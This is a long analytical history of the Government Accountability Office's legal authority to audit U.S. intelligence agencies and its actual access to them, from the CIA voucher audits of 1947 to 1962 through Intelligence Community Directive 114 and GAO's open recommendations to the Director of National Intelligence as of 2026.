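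A single channel also makes responsibility clear. Marvin Ott, a former deputy staff director of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told the 2008 hearing that oversight works best when agencies know whom they answer to and don't have to repeat themselves to several overseers. If two committees do all the oversight, Congress knows whom to blame when they miss something. GAO, by contrast, works for many committees, and its own staff started two of the four reviews that worried Moskowitz in 1994.

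Ott believed the arrangement had worked. In the 1980s, he said, the Senate committee had an audit staff of about three people who were good enough to debate the choice of multibillion-dollar satellite systems with agency heads. But in 2008 he supported a role for GAO because he thought oversight of that quality had disappeared during the 1990s.

### The practical case against it

The two intelligence committees may be too small to oversee intelligence alone. In his written statement to the hearing, Aftergood (2008) estimated that about 50 committee staff were overseeing an intelligence budget of about $50 billion, or $1 billion per staff member. Total intelligence spending had been $26.6 billion ten years earlier. He quoted Mary Sturtevant, a Senate Intelligence Committee staff member, who wrote in 1992 that "the great majority" of continuing programs went unscrutinized. Committees look at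 what is new or controversial. A program that Congress approved years ago and that nobody complains about can go a long time without the routine checking that auditors do.

The committees also lacked the relevant skills. According to Ott, they had never adequately overseen management practices, even in their best years. He cited Trailblazer, a modernization program that the National Security Agency (NSA) announced in 2001. It had three main contractors and some 30 partners, and cost well over $1 billion before the agency gave it up. Ott thought that GAO could have helped. Walker said at the same hearing that GAO still had office space at the NSA but left it empty because nobody in Congress had asked for work there. The NSA generally cooperated with auditors, so exclusivity probably did not keep GAO away. Winning the legal argument would achieve little unless committees then requested audits.

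Other committees also need information about intelligence work, because the departments of Justice, Energy, State, the Treasury and Homeland Security all have intelligence offices, and each department answers to its own committees. When GAO studies a government-wide problem, such as slow security clearances, it may have to leave out the agencies with the most cleared staff, a gap that Aftergood said qualifies the results.

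The fear of leaks has less support than the concern about trust. Walker knew of no leak of classified information from GAO, and Aftergood found no record of one. In the early 1980s, the Senate Intelligence Committee investigated an allegation that Soviet spies had infiltrated GAO, but found no evidence for it. This record is reassuring but incomplete, since GAO has seen very little of what the CIA considers most sensitive.

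Walker asked his counterparts abroad, and those in all the major industrialized nations said they audit intelligence agencies. Most typically do so only when their intelligence committees ask, and report only to those committees. This compromise uses trained auditors while keeping the committees as the single channel for oversight.

### The Glenn and Akaka bills

In July 1987, a year before Kmiec wrote his opinion, Senator John Glenn, who chaired the Governmental Affairs Committee, introduced a bill (S. 1458) that would have confirmed GAO's authority to audit the CIA. The bill followed the Iran-Contra affair, in which Reagan administration officials had secretly sold arms to Iran and sent some of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. Glenn argued that carefully controlled audits would make future abuses less likely and increase public support for the agency.

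According to Ott, who watched the debate closely, opponents of the bill mainly argued that Congress had the problem under control. The Senate Intelligence Committee was doing its job well, and Congress was about to give the CIA an independent inspector general, which it did in 1989. The CIA's leadership also disliked the idea of GAO audits. Ronald Marks, who spent 16 years at the agency, recalled that senior managers cringed whenever anyone mentioned GAO.

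Akaka revived the proposal in September 2006 as S. 3968, and again in January 2007 as S. 82, with H.R. 978 as its House counterpart. The bill would have let any committee with jurisdiction ask GAO to review an intelligence agency's management, including matters such as finances, staffing and technology. Only the intelligence committees or the majority and minority leaders could request an audit of sources and methods or covert action. For those audits, GAO would have to work in the agency's offices and report only to the requester, the DNI and the head of the agency.

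One clause dealt directly with Kmiec's reasoning. It would have ruled out any implied exemption by requiring "specific statutory language" to limit GAO's access to intelligence agencies. GAO supported the bill but wanted Congress to describe it as reaffirming existing authority, because a law that appeared to grant new authority might suggest that GAO had lacked it.

Lee Hamilton and Slade Gorton, two members of the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks, agreed that GAO should have the same authority over intelligence agencies as over others. The DNI, Mike McConnell, objected in a March 2007 letter to the Senate Intelligence Committee, writing that the agencies had traditionally stayed out of GAO reviews of intelligence activities because of their duty to protect sources and methods. Akaka's bill addressed that concern with its special rules, but Aftergood doubted that any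 such rules would satisfy agencies that used the term so loosely.

Aftergood expected the intelligence committees to be a harder obstacle than the DNI, because they seemed to value their exclusive relationship with the agencies as much as the agencies did. Walker told the hearing that the committees were "part of the problem". The Senate had sent Akaka's 2006 bill to its Intelligence Committee, which gave the committee the first say on a measure that would reduce its own control over intelligence oversight. None of these bills became law. In 2010 Congress accepted what the Congressional Record (2010) calls a compromise, which left the DNI to write a directive on GAO's access and did not resolve the legal dispute.

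### What the courts have not decided

No court has ruled on whether the Intelligence Oversight Act cut off GAO's access, which the exclusivity claim assumes. *Walker v. Cheney* left open whether section 717 excludes the President's constitutional functions, and no court has decided that question. The CIA's belief that a presidential designation covers everything it does is also untested.

Courts have said more about executive privilege, though not in a case about GAO. The Supreme Court recognized the privilege in 1974, and a federal appeals court suggested in 1977 that even a claim based on national security does not give the executive branch complete discretion to refuse Congress. Kmiec thought the 1977 case carried less weight for foreign policy because it concerned wiretaps on Americans.

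The 2017 Act may have strengthened GAO's position, because the 1980 oversight law is no longer Congress's most recent legislation on access to records. The executive branch could reply that auditing intelligence was never part of GAO's duties, so the 2017 Act changes nothing.

To get an answer, GAO would need to sue over a record outside the President's designation, preferably one that a committee had already demanded. The FBI's staffing information might have been a suitable case in 2010, because the Judiciary committees oversee the bureau and could have demanded it themselves.

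## How the CIA and the Defense Department have treated auditors

The legal dispute is unresolved, so each agency has largely decided for itself what GAO may see. GAO checked the CIA's ordinary spending for more than a decade, tried to audit its programs and gave up in 1962. The Defense Department, which contains most of the intelligence agencies, has let auditors work inside the National Security Agency and examine some of the department's most secret weapons.

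### The CIA audits of 1947 to 1962

GAO began auditing the CIA soon after Congress created the agency in 1947. A 1949 law let the director certify secret spending, which could have ended the audits, but the director asked GAO to continue. Comptroller General Elmer Staats (1975) told a House select committee on intelligence that GAO's auditors checked vouchered spending, the part backed by ordinary supporting papers, at the CIA. They referred payments that looked questionable to the CIA's own comptroller to correct. They did not examine unvouchered funds or the agency's policies and practices.

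By the late 1950s GAO was auditing programs elsewhere in the government and wanted to do the same at the CIA. In May 1959 the Comptroller General wrote to the House Armed Services subcommittee that oversaw the CIA before the intelligence committees existed. He proposed replacing the voucher checks with a broader audit and promised not to evaluate intelligence activities themselves. He also asked the subcommittee to tell the CIA that it wanted the change.

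The CIA's director agreed in October that GAO could expand its work in a considerable portion of the agency, with two limits. Auditors could not examine spending that he certified, a limit that followed from the 1949 law. They also had to stay away from vouchered payments that supported highly confidential operations. He explained that there were many such payments, harmless in themselves, because the agency tried to use certification sparingly. This second limit had no clear boundary, because almost any lease or payroll might support an operation. The Comptroller General accepted both limits for a trial period and warned that he would reconsider if they left GAO with nothing worthwhile to do.

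On May 16, 1961, after 19 months, he concluded that GAO did not have enough access and announced that it would stop. The auditors had fairly good access to the open work of the CIA's intelligence component, but there was little in it to audit. They had no access to the plans component, which ran covert operations. In the support component, open and confidential activities were too intertwined for GAO to carry out a reasonably comprehensive audit.

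The CIA and its overseers asked GAO to stay. The director wrote the next day that the audits had helped his officials correct problems. The chairman of the Armed Services Committee argued that even a limited check of the open accounts was worth having. GAO kept up a limited audit for another year and then repeated its case for withdrawing. In July 1962 the chairman agreed. He considered the CIA's restrictions necessary and noted that the agency had strengthened its internal audit.

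The letters that Staats described show that the CIA director stated his limits before GAO agreed to them. They support a milder judgment than that of MuckRock, a news site that publishes government records, which calls the CIA's cooperation in these years "obviously sabotaged". GAO had a good reason for choosing to leave, because a committee that knows auditors are working at an agency may assume that they have checked its programs, even if they have seen only its vouchers. But GAO's withdrawal also ended the voucher checks, which the CIA had been willing to continue.

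### Staats's testimony in 1975

Staats told the House committee that GAO had not pressed for intelligence reviews on its own initiative because it expected "little practical result". Few of its auditors had the special clearances that intelligence work required. Even when an agency supplied information, GAO seldom saw enough of the underlying records to verify it.

He illustrated this with a request from Senator Charles Percy, who in July 1974 asked for the budget and staff of every federal unit that did police, investigative or intelligence work. GAO sent a questionnaire to 173 units. Six departments and agencies volunteered figures on intelligence, but officials formally refused to provide them for the CIA, the NSA and some other sensitive defense activities. In most cases they referred GAO to the congressional committees that oversaw intelligence. GAO could not verify any of the defense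 intelligence figures it received.

GAO and the FBI also disagreed about verification during an audit of the FBI's domestic intelligence work. The FBI feared that letting auditors read its case files would frighten off informants, so it wrote summaries of cases that GAO had picked at random. GAO then proposed to check the summaries against randomly chosen documents from the files, with informants' names blocked out by the FBI. The FBI director and the Attorney General refused. Without that check, GAO would know only what the FBI chose to put in the summaries, and Staats said GAO would have to qualify its report.

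The CIA's cooperation depended on who wanted the audit. In the fall of 1974 it gave GAO none of the information GAO needed for two requests, one from the chairman of a House foreign affairs subcommittee and one from Senator James Abourezk. But it gave "excellent cooperation" to two reviews that GAO did for the House Armed Services subcommittee on intelligence. Those reviews examined how the CIA had disposed of businesses it owned, and the GAO staff who did them had security clearances but no special intelligence clearances.

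Staats did not rule out asking Congress for explicit authority to audit intelligence agencies, but for the time being he preferred to help the committees that oversaw them.

### The failed talks after 1994

GAO soon made this caution a rule. In *Requests for Intelligence Information*, an undated memorandum from 1978 or later, the Comptroller General told his managers to seek information about intelligence activities only if a committee chairman had asked for the work or GAO had an explicit understanding with the agency. For all other audits, staff could ask only for "intelligence product", meaning finished analysis, and could not use it to judge the quality of the analysis. He had assured the Director of Central Intelligence that GAO would follow these procedures. GAO had thus accepted, for its own planning, much of the distinction between sharing conclusions and submitting to oversight that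 the CIA made firm policy in 1994.

The CIA was proud of having kept GAO out. MuckRock's *CIA's 60 year war with the Government Accountability Office* quotes a 1980s memorandum in which the agency's executive director wrote that it had "held the GAO and their armies of auditors at bay" for 40 years. GAO had in fact audited CIA vouchers during that time.

In December 1993 GAO told the Director of Central Intelligence, James Woolsey, that it would request documents on defense programs in the national intelligence budget. Defense agencies ran these programs, but the director prepared their budget. His office refused in April 1994. Stanley Moskowitz's memorandum followed in July, and Woolsey approved its recommendations, according to MuckRock.

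After GAO complained to several senior members of Congress, the CIA agreed to negotiate a written agreement on access, but the talks failed. Hinton testified in 2001 that GAO had since dealt with the CIA case by case and had largely stopped seeking wider access because Congress, and the intelligence committees in particular, asked for so little work on the CIA.

### How the CIA answered GAO's requests

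By 2001 GAO could sort the CIA's answers into three groups: full access, restricted access and refusal.

The CIA usually gave GAO full access when GAO wanted its view of a foreign threat. For a review of the State Department's anthrax vaccination program, GAO asked about chemical and biological threats to Americans overseas. The CIA arranged a meeting within two weeks and followed it with a written statement. For GAO's work on security in the Balkans, the CIA gave briefings and agreed to let one GAO employee see regular intelligence reports.

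Restricted access often meant that auditors could look at a document but not keep it, or could hear about a subject without seeing any documents. During a review of equal employment opportunity and staff discipline, CIA officials let auditors read personnel rules and take notes but would not show them files on individual cases. The NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency did show them such files. During a review of radio-frequency weapons, which can disable electronics, the CIA gave GAO one meeting about the technology but no documents on foreign research.

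In one case, the CIA refused to meet GAO auditors to discuss how it produced its national intelligence estimates on missile threats. These estimates are formal judgments that the intelligence agencies prepare for senior officials. Officials at the departments of Defense, State and Energy told GAO that the CIA had asked them not to cooperate either. The CIA also refused to tell GAO how many classified computer systems it had and what kind they were, saying that such information was a matter for the committees that oversee intelligence.

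Hinton testified that these refusals "are not related to the classification level of the material". He added that many GAO staff already had the high-level clearances and special access the work required. He said the CIA refused whenever it thought a request implied oversight.

For its reviews of counterterrorism programs, GAO could read some national intelligence estimates at the CIA and take notes, but the CIA would not discuss even the general process for writing one. In another case, the CIA withheld forms that recorded whether White House personnel had received the proper clearances, which are surely less sensitive than a briefing on biological weapons.

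GAO chose these examples for a hearing about its own access, and the CIA might have explained some of them differently. For instance, a count of classified computer systems could be useful to a foreign intelligence service. But the CIA sent no witness to the hearing, and Frederick Kaiser of the Congressional Research Service later told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that the CIA had declined even an invitation to testify in secret. The CIA's director offered the computer security information to the House Intelligence Committee instead, and the CIA pointed out that the House committee's chairman approved.

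### GAO at the National Security Agency

The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications, belongs to the Defense Department. In 1955 its director asked GAO for an auditor, and the Comptroller General assigned one employee to work there permanently. Staats said in 1975 that the auditor checked vouchers and accounts on site, where all the papers stayed, and could settle a doubtful payment by talking to the officials responsible. By then, GAO had published no formal report on this work in 20 years. Until 1973, only two or three GAO employees held the necessary special clearance at any one time.

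Under the NSA's own secrecy law, no other law requires the agency to disclose its organization, activities or employees' names. The NSA could have cited this law to keep GAO out. GAO interpreted it as a ban on publishing what auditors found, and its resident auditor stayed at the agency.

This work consisted of financial checks and a very limited look at purchasing, much like the work GAO had given up at the CIA because it was too narrow. By 1975 the two agencies were informally discussing management reviews, perhaps starting with data processing and communications. GAO's patience seems to have worked. In the 1994 CIA memorandum, Moskowitz reported that a whole GAO team was permanently in residence, "resulting in nearly continuous contact". The NSA gave auditors the detailed budget books it prepared for Congress if they needed them for a valid audit and could store them securely, a practice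 Moskowitz wanted to end.

Other defense intelligence agencies were less open. The Defense Intelligence Agency had long worked actively with GAO, but mostly on its analysis of foreign matters rather than on how the agency was managed. The National Reconnaissance Office, which builds spy satellites, had dealt with GAO only over contract protests and did not share its budget books.

### Audits of secret weapons programs

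GAO has more experience with the Defense Department's special access programs, often called "black" programs. By 1987 its staff journal, *The GAO Review*, had published an article on how to audit highly classified Air Force programs. In July 1986 a House subcommittee chairman asked GAO to review how the Lockheed Corporation controlled classified documents for a special access program. GAO followed up in 1987 by examining Lockheed's corrective actions, which included an automated tracking system, an inventory of secret documents and staff training. GAO also tested the tracking system.

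Congress then ordered a review of how the department created such programs. GAO's *Special Access Programs* (1988) found that the department had no clear definition of a special access program and could not determine how many it had. No central office knew of them all. Officials justified the extra secrecy by citing a program's sensitivity, without showing that normal security would be inadequate.

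Representative Barbara Boxer, concerned about reports of unmonitored growth in spending on these programs, requested a second audit. In *Special Access Programs*, Phillips and Sapp (1989) sampled about 30 programs that were developing or buying equipment and traced who inside the department had reviewed them. They found that the number of defense audit and inspection agencies reviewing such programs had risen from two in 1978 to eight. But the Air Force and the Navy were not sending the required annual reports on security and audits to the official responsible for monitoring compliance. The military services had also used more contracts that removed a contractor's site from the usual security inspections, with the number rising from 63 in 1971 to 1,061 in 1987.

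The full report stayed classified. The public summary mentioned the B-2 bomber and two other weapons as examples of special access programs but did not identify the programs in the sample. GAO recommended making defense organizations obey the existing rules and sending the Secretary of Defense a yearly report on organizations that broke them. According to GAO's record, a revised directive carried out the first recommendation. The department had signed that directive in January 1989, two months before GAO issued its classified report, so the report cannot have prompted it, although the long audit may have. The department rejected the second recommendation because it preferred to report serious cases as needed. GAO objected that this had not worked in the past.

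GAO's *Defense Acquisition* (1992) summarizes a classified audit of special access programs. The auditors checked whether the programs followed the law and how the Defense Department controlled their money. They also compared their results with those of ordinary weapons programs, which required access to both kinds of program. The department monitored the secret programs less well, with weaker controls over contracts and technical matters and poorer records. It also disguised their funding in unclassified budget documents. Even so, cost increases, delays and performance problems were similar in both groups.

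GAO concluded that the department had strengthened and centralized its oversight and was giving Congress adequate information. It attributed the change to "congressional and other external pressures". GAO's audits were presumably part of that pressure, but the summary does not separate their effect from the effect of the complaints Congress had been making since the mid-1980s.

Both audits are more than 30 years old. In February 2025, GAO reported that the Defense Department's comments on GAO's drafts and its security reviews of them had become much slower between December 2022 and November 2024. An agency that gives auditors the records can still weaken an audit by taking months to clear the report.

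### Why the two differ

The law explains only part of the difference, since the Defense Department had much the same legal arguments available as the CIA and chose to use them less. The CIA has its certified accounts, and its director had a special duty to protect intelligence sources and methods. But the main provisions on GAO's access, and the limits on its power to sue, also apply to defense intelligence agencies. Moskowitz wrote in the CIA memorandum that in theory every intelligence agency could refuse on the same grounds as the CIA. The Defense Department's directive at the time allowed its agencies to withhold intelligence records, but barred them from denying such records "categorically" to cleared auditors with a need to know. By 2006 the department was instructing its staff to "cooperate fully with the GAO", as Aftergood noted.

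Budget control explains more. The Defense Department depends every year on the armed services and appropriations committees, which are used to working with GAO. A 1987 law required the department to report on its special access programs to the defense committees, so it could hardly claim that Congress had no role in overseeing them. Moskowitz advised the director not to extend the restrictions to how defense agencies carried out their intelligence programs, because that would cause a conflict with the Secretary of Defense and possibly with the armed services committees. But the NSA shared its budget books with GAO even though its money came through the same national intelligence budget as the CIA's, so budget control can't be the whole explanation.

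Habit also affects how the agencies treat auditors. Officials at the NSA had worked alongside a GAO auditor since 1955, while most of those at the CIA in 2001 had never seen one audit their agency. Ronald Marks, the former CIA official, told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee in 2008 that resistance came less from the agency's leaders than from long-serving officials below them, who had grown up in a culture of secrecy. But habit cannot explain how the difference began, since both agencies had started by inviting GAO to check their vouchers. They diverged after GAO demanded a program audit at the CIA and left when it couldn't get one, while at the NSA it accepted more limited work and stayed.

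GAO itself describes demand from congressional committees as the decisive factor. Hinton said in 2001 that almost 90 percent of GAO's staff time directly supported congressional requests. To challenge the CIA on its own initiative, GAO would have to draw staff from its small reserve. Committees can also press an agency in ways that GAO cannot, through budgets, legislation and subpoenas. Hinton therefore expected no major change without substantial support from Congress, which he said had to include the intelligence committees.

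Hinton's own cases show why he singled out those two committees. House committees or subcommittees had requested every audit in which he reported a refusal, and the CIA still turned GAO away. One of the requests came from the House Armed Services Committee. When a subcommittee of that committee oversaw the CIA in the 1970s, its requests had been enough to get GAO into the agency. By the 1990s the CIA answered mainly to the intelligence committees, which had generally not asked GAO for reviews.

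The intelligence committees had reasons not to ask for GAO's help. The Senate committee had its own small audit staff, which MuckRock describes as an alternative to GAO. In 2008, Walker spoke of an "iron triangle" between the intelligence agencies and their committees, with key staff moving back and forth.

GAO has some interest in blaming its absence from the CIA on a lack of demand for audits, because that makes the absence look like a choice by Congress rather than a defeat for GAO. Demand also depends on access, since a committee chairman who expects the CIA to refuse an audit has little reason to request one, just as GAO saw little point in proposing one in 1975.

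## The intelligence directive of 2011 and the audits made under it

By February 2010 both chambers of Congress had passed bills that would have settled the dispute over intelligence records in GAO's favor. The White House threatened a veto, and Congress instead left the rules to the Director of National Intelligence (DNI). His directive took effect in June 2011, and auditors have worked under it since.

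### The veto threat of 2010

Section 335 of the intelligence authorization bills for fiscal year 2010 would have reaffirmed GAO's right to information from intelligence agencies. On March 15, 2010, Peter Orszag, the White House budget director, told Congress that it was one of three kinds of provision that could lead to a veto. The Federation of American Scientists' *Admin Threatens Veto Over GAO Role in Intel Oversight* quotes his objection that GAO audits would "fundamentally change" the system of oversight through the intelligence committees and disturb the committees' long-standing relationship with the agencies.

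The threat was awkward for Leon Panetta, then the CIA's director, because as a congressman in 1987 he had introduced a bill to require the Comptroller General to audit the CIA's accounts and evaluate its programs "notwithstanding any other provision of law".

Members of the U.S. Congress (2010), among them Senator Akaka, wrote to President Barack Obama on March 23 to defend section 335. They wanted GAO to review the security clearance process, the sharing of information on homeland security, and personnel management. They also pointed out that GAO would do its most sensitive audits on site under close control. The administration repeated its threat when supporters tried to attach the provision to the annual defense bill that spring. An opponent of that move, in a speech archived by Vote Smart, called the GAO dispute one of the main reasons, if not the only one, why there was still no intelligence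 bill.

That was a serious problem for the intelligence committees, because they exercise much of their influence through intelligence authorization bills and Congress had not enacted one since December 2004. In August 2010 the Senate passed a version with no GAO provision, but the House did not take it up.

### Section 348

The compromise was section 348 of a new version of the bill, introduced in September and signed into law on October 7, 2010. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, explained it in the Congressional Record's *Intelligence Authorization Act* (2010). She said the DNI would consult the Comptroller General, but the result would be "the DNI's directive". She cited as a precedent the Defense Department's directive on GAO access to special access programs, which she said had resolved earlier problems there.

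Robert Litt, general counsel of the DNI's office, withdrew the veto threat the same day. He wrote that nothing in the section changed the underlying law on GAO's access. He read the section as giving the DNI "wide latitude" to make the directive fit the statutes on GAO, the National Security Act and the opinions of the Office of Legal Counsel. One of those opinions, from 1988, denied GAO any right to intelligence records. Litt would have liked Congress to write his reading into the bill.

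Congress did not do so. The US Code's *Information access by the Comptroller General of the United States* (2021) requires the directive to be consistent with the two bodies of statute and does not mention legal opinions. The DNI had to send the directive to Congress by May 1, 2011, along with any comments from the Comptroller General, and it would take effect 60 days later. It did not need Congress's approval, so members who disliked it would have to pass a new law, probably over another veto threat.

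POGO's *Congress Compromises with Executive Branch on Oversight of Intel Community* objected that this gave the DNI far too much authority over what Congress could see. The DNI has a stake in what Congress sees, because GAO audits the DNI's own office as well as the agencies the DNI oversees.

### The draft of March 2011

The first draft seemed to confirm POGO's fear. *DNI Drags Heels on GAO Access to Intelligence* (Aftergood, 2011) quotes a congressional official who called it "shockingly bad". The draft defined the intelligence information that agencies could withhold broadly enough to include law enforcement and military information related to national security. It also denied GAO information on budgets, and on personnel if the details might reveal intelligence strategy, capabilities or operations. The official concluded that GAO would be unable to look at "anything that involves money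 or people".

Aftergood also warned that because the draft would apply to every intelligence agency, it could undermine GAO's audits of military intelligence, which the Defense Department had long allowed. Intelligence officials replied that they were still working on the text and did not mean to weaken GAO.

The revised final text of the directive has no exclusion for personnel information, and it includes a statement that the directive is not meant to reduce the support agencies already give GAO. It still restricts information on funding.

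### What the directive requires

In 2011 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued Intelligence Community Directive 114 (ICD 114), *Comptroller General Access to Intelligence Community Information*. It begins with a policy of cooperating with GAO "to the fullest extent possible" and requires each agency's written procedures to include a presumption of cooperation. Agencies should generally give cleared auditors finished intelligence reports relevant to a review, information on how government-wide programs are run, and anything already public.

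Agencies may not refuse GAO "categorically", and they may not withhold information solely because the money for an activity came from the National Intelligence Program, the budget for national rather than purely military intelligence. An agency that won't release a particular record must work with GAO on an alternative. The directive doesn't specify what form this takes, but a briefing or a summary would be the obvious choices.

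The largest exception concerns what the directive calls "core national intelligence capabilities and activities". These include collection operations, analyses and analytical techniques, counterintelligence operations, and intelligence funding. If GAO audits one of these, agencies generally may not give it information within the purview of the intelligence committees. For other audits, they may provide such information case by case.

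Whether the exception applies depends on the subject of the audit as well as the content of the record. An agency could show GAO a contract during a study of hiring but withhold it during a study of how the agency collects intelligence. GAO therefore has to describe its work carefully, especially since each request must state its purpose in writing.

Gene Dodaro, by then Comptroller General, called the passage on core activities "the key area in the directive that gives us concern". FAS's *Intelligence Agencies Are Told to Cooperate with GAO* quotes his letter of April 28, 2011, in which he warned that agencies had taken a "very expansive view" of intelligence before and might do so again. A congressional official told FAS that he had read the passage dozens of times and interpreted it differently each time.

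In October 2011 the CIA issued a regulation that interpreted the directive broadly. Kel McClanahan, who runs the public interest law firm National Security Counselors, attached the regulation to his *Testimony Before the House of Representatives Legislative Branch Appropriations Subcommittee* (McClanahan, 2022). The regulation's list of restricted audits omits the word "core" and covers "intelligence capabilities related to national intelligence activities", which could describe most of what the agency owns. Dodaro had predicted this kind of broadening less than six months earlier.

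The directive says that information about sources and methods, or about covert action, "shall not be provided". This bar is absolute, without the word "generally" that qualifies the clause on core activities. It covers the information itself, whatever the audit is about. The directive does not define sources and methods, so its strictest rule depends on a term that the CIA once stretched to cover its total budget for 1964. A separate clause preserves the exemption for spending that officials certify without vouchers.

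The head of each agency decides what GAO may see, but only for information that originated at that agency. If the CIA holds a Defense Intelligence Agency file, GAO has to get the Defense Intelligence Agency's consent. A study that covers eight agencies may therefore need eight decisions, and one refusal can leave the comparison incomplete.

An agency that refuses a GAO request must promptly explain the refusal in writing and send a copy to the DNI's legislative affairs office. This was an improvement for auditors whom officials had previously put off with silence or a meeting. But the directive does not require the agency to send a copy to the committee that requested the audit, and it does not say that the DNI's staff must review the refusal. GAO can appeal only to more senior officials at the same agency.

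The directive leaves GAO's statutory steps, such as the demand letter, in place.

### Three requests under the directive

If a committee asks how many contractors work for the intelligence agencies, GAO has a good claim to an answer, because workforce management is not on the list of core activities. An agency might object that contractor costs reveal its funding, but using spending figures does not make an audit of staffing an audit of funding, and the agency would still have to look for an alternative, such as counts without costs. GAO has made such a request and received most of what it needed, though the totals remained classified.

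The answer to a request to find out why a spy satellite is over budget is much harder to predict. Buying satellites is a management activity, and GAO reviews the same kind of problem in weapons programs every year. But the satellite also collects intelligence, and its cost is a matter of intelligence funding. The directive's text would allow an official either to call the audit a review of core capabilities or to let GAO see the schedule, the test reports and the percentage by which costs had grown, while withholding the dollar figures.

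The source of the satellite's funding also matters. If the Defense Department runs the project without national intelligence money, the department's own rules on GAO take priority, and its agencies have usually been more open. If the National Intelligence Program funds any part of the project, ICD 114 governs requests for national intelligence information.

GAO almost certainly could not tell a committee how accurate an analytic method is. Auditors would need to learn how analysts use the method, to collect its past results and to compare them with what turned out to be true. "Analytical techniques" are on the list of core activities, and a description of the method could also fall under the absolute bar on sources and methods. GAO might be able to read the finished reports for another review, but it could not examine how analysts had reached their conclusions. The committee would have to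 rely on the agency's own evaluation, or on an intelligence committee willing to ask for the data and able to interpret it.

### The FBI's vacancies

The first real test of the directive, ICD 114, was GAO's stalled review of counterterrorism staffing at the FBI. In 2009 the FBI had offered GAO its vacancy figures, except for positions over which it shared authority with the DNI's office. According to Senator Charles Grassley, most counterterrorism jobs fell under the national intelligence budget, so the exception left out much of what GAO was reviewing. The directive ruled out refusals made solely on that ground.

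GAO finished the audit in 2012, after a two-year suspension. According to Eurasia Review's *FBI Reports Shortage Of Counterterrorism Experts*, the share of vacant posts in the FBI's Counterterrorism Division had fallen from 26 percent in fiscal year 2005 to 6 percent in 2011. Most vacancies arose because employees moved to other parts of the bureau. Secrecy News (2012) called the report about as mundane as it could be, and wondered why the FBI and the Justice Department had resisted it so stubbornly. Their resistance had little to do with the sensitivity of the information, so a directive was enough to overcome it.

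### Contractors in the civilian agencies

GAO then carried out a larger audit at eight civilian intelligence agencies and offices, including the CIA, to find out how many "core" contractors they used and why. Core contractors work alongside government employees on similar tasks. GAO completed a classified report in September 2013 and an unclassified version in early 2014.

The agencies' inventory was unreliable. GAO reviewed 287 contract records from fiscal years 2010 and 2011. In about a fifth of them, the agencies had overstated or understated their spending commitments by more than 10 percent, according to FedScoop. Forty percent lacked evidence for the reasons the agencies gave for using contractors. Nextgov's *Does the intelligence community have a handle on its contractor workforce?* (2014) adds that changes in how contractors' work was defined and how the agencies counted full-time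 workers made the numbers hard to track over time.

GAO's sample left out some records that were too sensitive to include, so GAO did not apply its percentages to all contracts. Outsiders cannot tell whether the missing records were better or worse than the rest. The total number of contractors and their cost stayed classified. Even so, GAO read individual contract files and used them to check the agencies' claims, which Staats had told Congress in 1975 that GAO could rarely do.

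In June 2014 Senator Thomas Carper told a U.S. Senate hearing that the inventory numbers "simply are not reliable", but the hearing was unusually friendly. GAO's Timothy DiNapoli said that ICD 114 had created a good framework, with a presumption of cooperation and more formal access, according to FAS's *GAO Oversight of Intelligence Community Contractors* (2016). He also thought the DNI had responded well to the recommendations. Stephanie O'Sullivan, the DNI's principal deputy, said agencies needed "outside eyes", and compared an agency that checks itself to a student who reads a term paper 50 times and never sees the typing error.

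### Security clearance data

Security clearances are a government-wide program, so ICD 114 directs agencies to share information about how they run the program. The DNI oversees the clearance process, and since 2019 the DNI's office has required more than 100 agencies to report data such as how long clearances take and how many investigations they have completed.

GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) tested these figures at seven agencies for fiscal year 2024 and found more than 60 percent of the selected data unreliable. Of the figures on timeliness, 86 percent were inaccurate, a third of them by 20 percent or more. Most of the errors came from a calculation method that did not follow the DNI's guidance. The method affected 95 percent of the clearances completed across the government, so much of what officials told Congress and the public from 2020 to 2024 made the process look faster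 than it was. Officials told GAO they had corrected the method for data from fiscal year 2025 onward.

GAO recommended that the DNI set up a process for checking the data and issue guidance to agencies on checking their own. The DNI's office neither accepted nor rejected the recommendations, but it objected that GAO's standards were meant for auditors and that the office had no traditional means of enforcement. In response, GAO revised its draft to ask the DNI to "monitor" whether agencies followed the guidance, rather than ensure that they did, and allowed the office to use other data standards.

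Only one of the seven agencies, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, is itself an intelligence agency, although Defense, Energy and the Treasury have intelligence offices. The audit shows that GAO can examine how the DNI manages a program across the government, but it provides much less evidence about GAO's access to the CIA.

### The open recommendations

In 2022 Congress required GAO to send the intelligence committees and the DNI a list each year, through 2028, of all open recommendations to the DNI. The DNI must then report within 120 days on what the office has done or plans to do about them. The counts below come from GAO (2023), GAO (2024), GAO (2025) and, for September 2026, GAO's *Director of National Intelligence*.

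| Year of list | Recommendations since 2011 | Still open | Priority recommendations that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 98 | 63 | 19 |
| 2024 | 108 | 39 | 15 |
| 2025 | 122 | 44 | 14 |
| 2026 | 139 | 57 | 6 |

The DNI's office made a lot of progress after the first list. By September 2024, at least 24 of the list's 63 recommendations were no longer open, though GAO had since made ten new ones. But between September 2025 and September 2026, GAO made 17 recommendations and the office completed only four. The overall implementation rate fell from 59 to 55 percent.

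The office also lags behind the government as a whole in implementing GAO's recommendations. *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), GAO's July 14 letter to the acting DNI, puts the implementation rate for recommendations made five years earlier at 77 percent across all agencies and 48 percent at his office.

The fall in priority recommendations from 14 to six overstates the progress made by the DNI's office, which had implemented only one of the previous year's 14. GAO had removed the priority label from eight others and then added one more recommendation to the list. Four of the remaining six are sensitive or classified, and the public letter mentions only their general subjects, such as counterterrorism and the oversight of business systems, so outsiders cannot judge whether the DNI has good reasons for leaving them open.

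The DNI's office often does not say whether it agrees with GAO's recommendations. For the 2026 list, GAO could record a position on only seven of the 57 open items, according to *The Intelligence Director's Office Hasn't Said Yes or No* (2026), a post on Bureaucracy Times, a blog about federal agencies. The post suggests that the office tends to finish what it has agreed to, so the unanswered items accumulate. That is plausible, but GAO's tally counts only formal written comments on drafts and misses answers given in other ways.

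Recommendations can also stay open for years after an agency agrees to them. In 2014 the DNI's office accepted two recommendations on how agencies revoke clearances, and both were still open in September 2025. In March 2024 it accepted three on access to secure facilities for employees with disabilities, and GAO still listed all three as open in September 2026.

The office also missed a deadline set by law and never answered GAO's 2024 list. Officials attributed this to delays caused partly by changes in leadership and organization, and promised to cover the missing year in their next response. ICD 114 separately requires agencies to write to the relevant committees within 60 days about any recommendation, but only "strongly encourages" them to comment on a draft.

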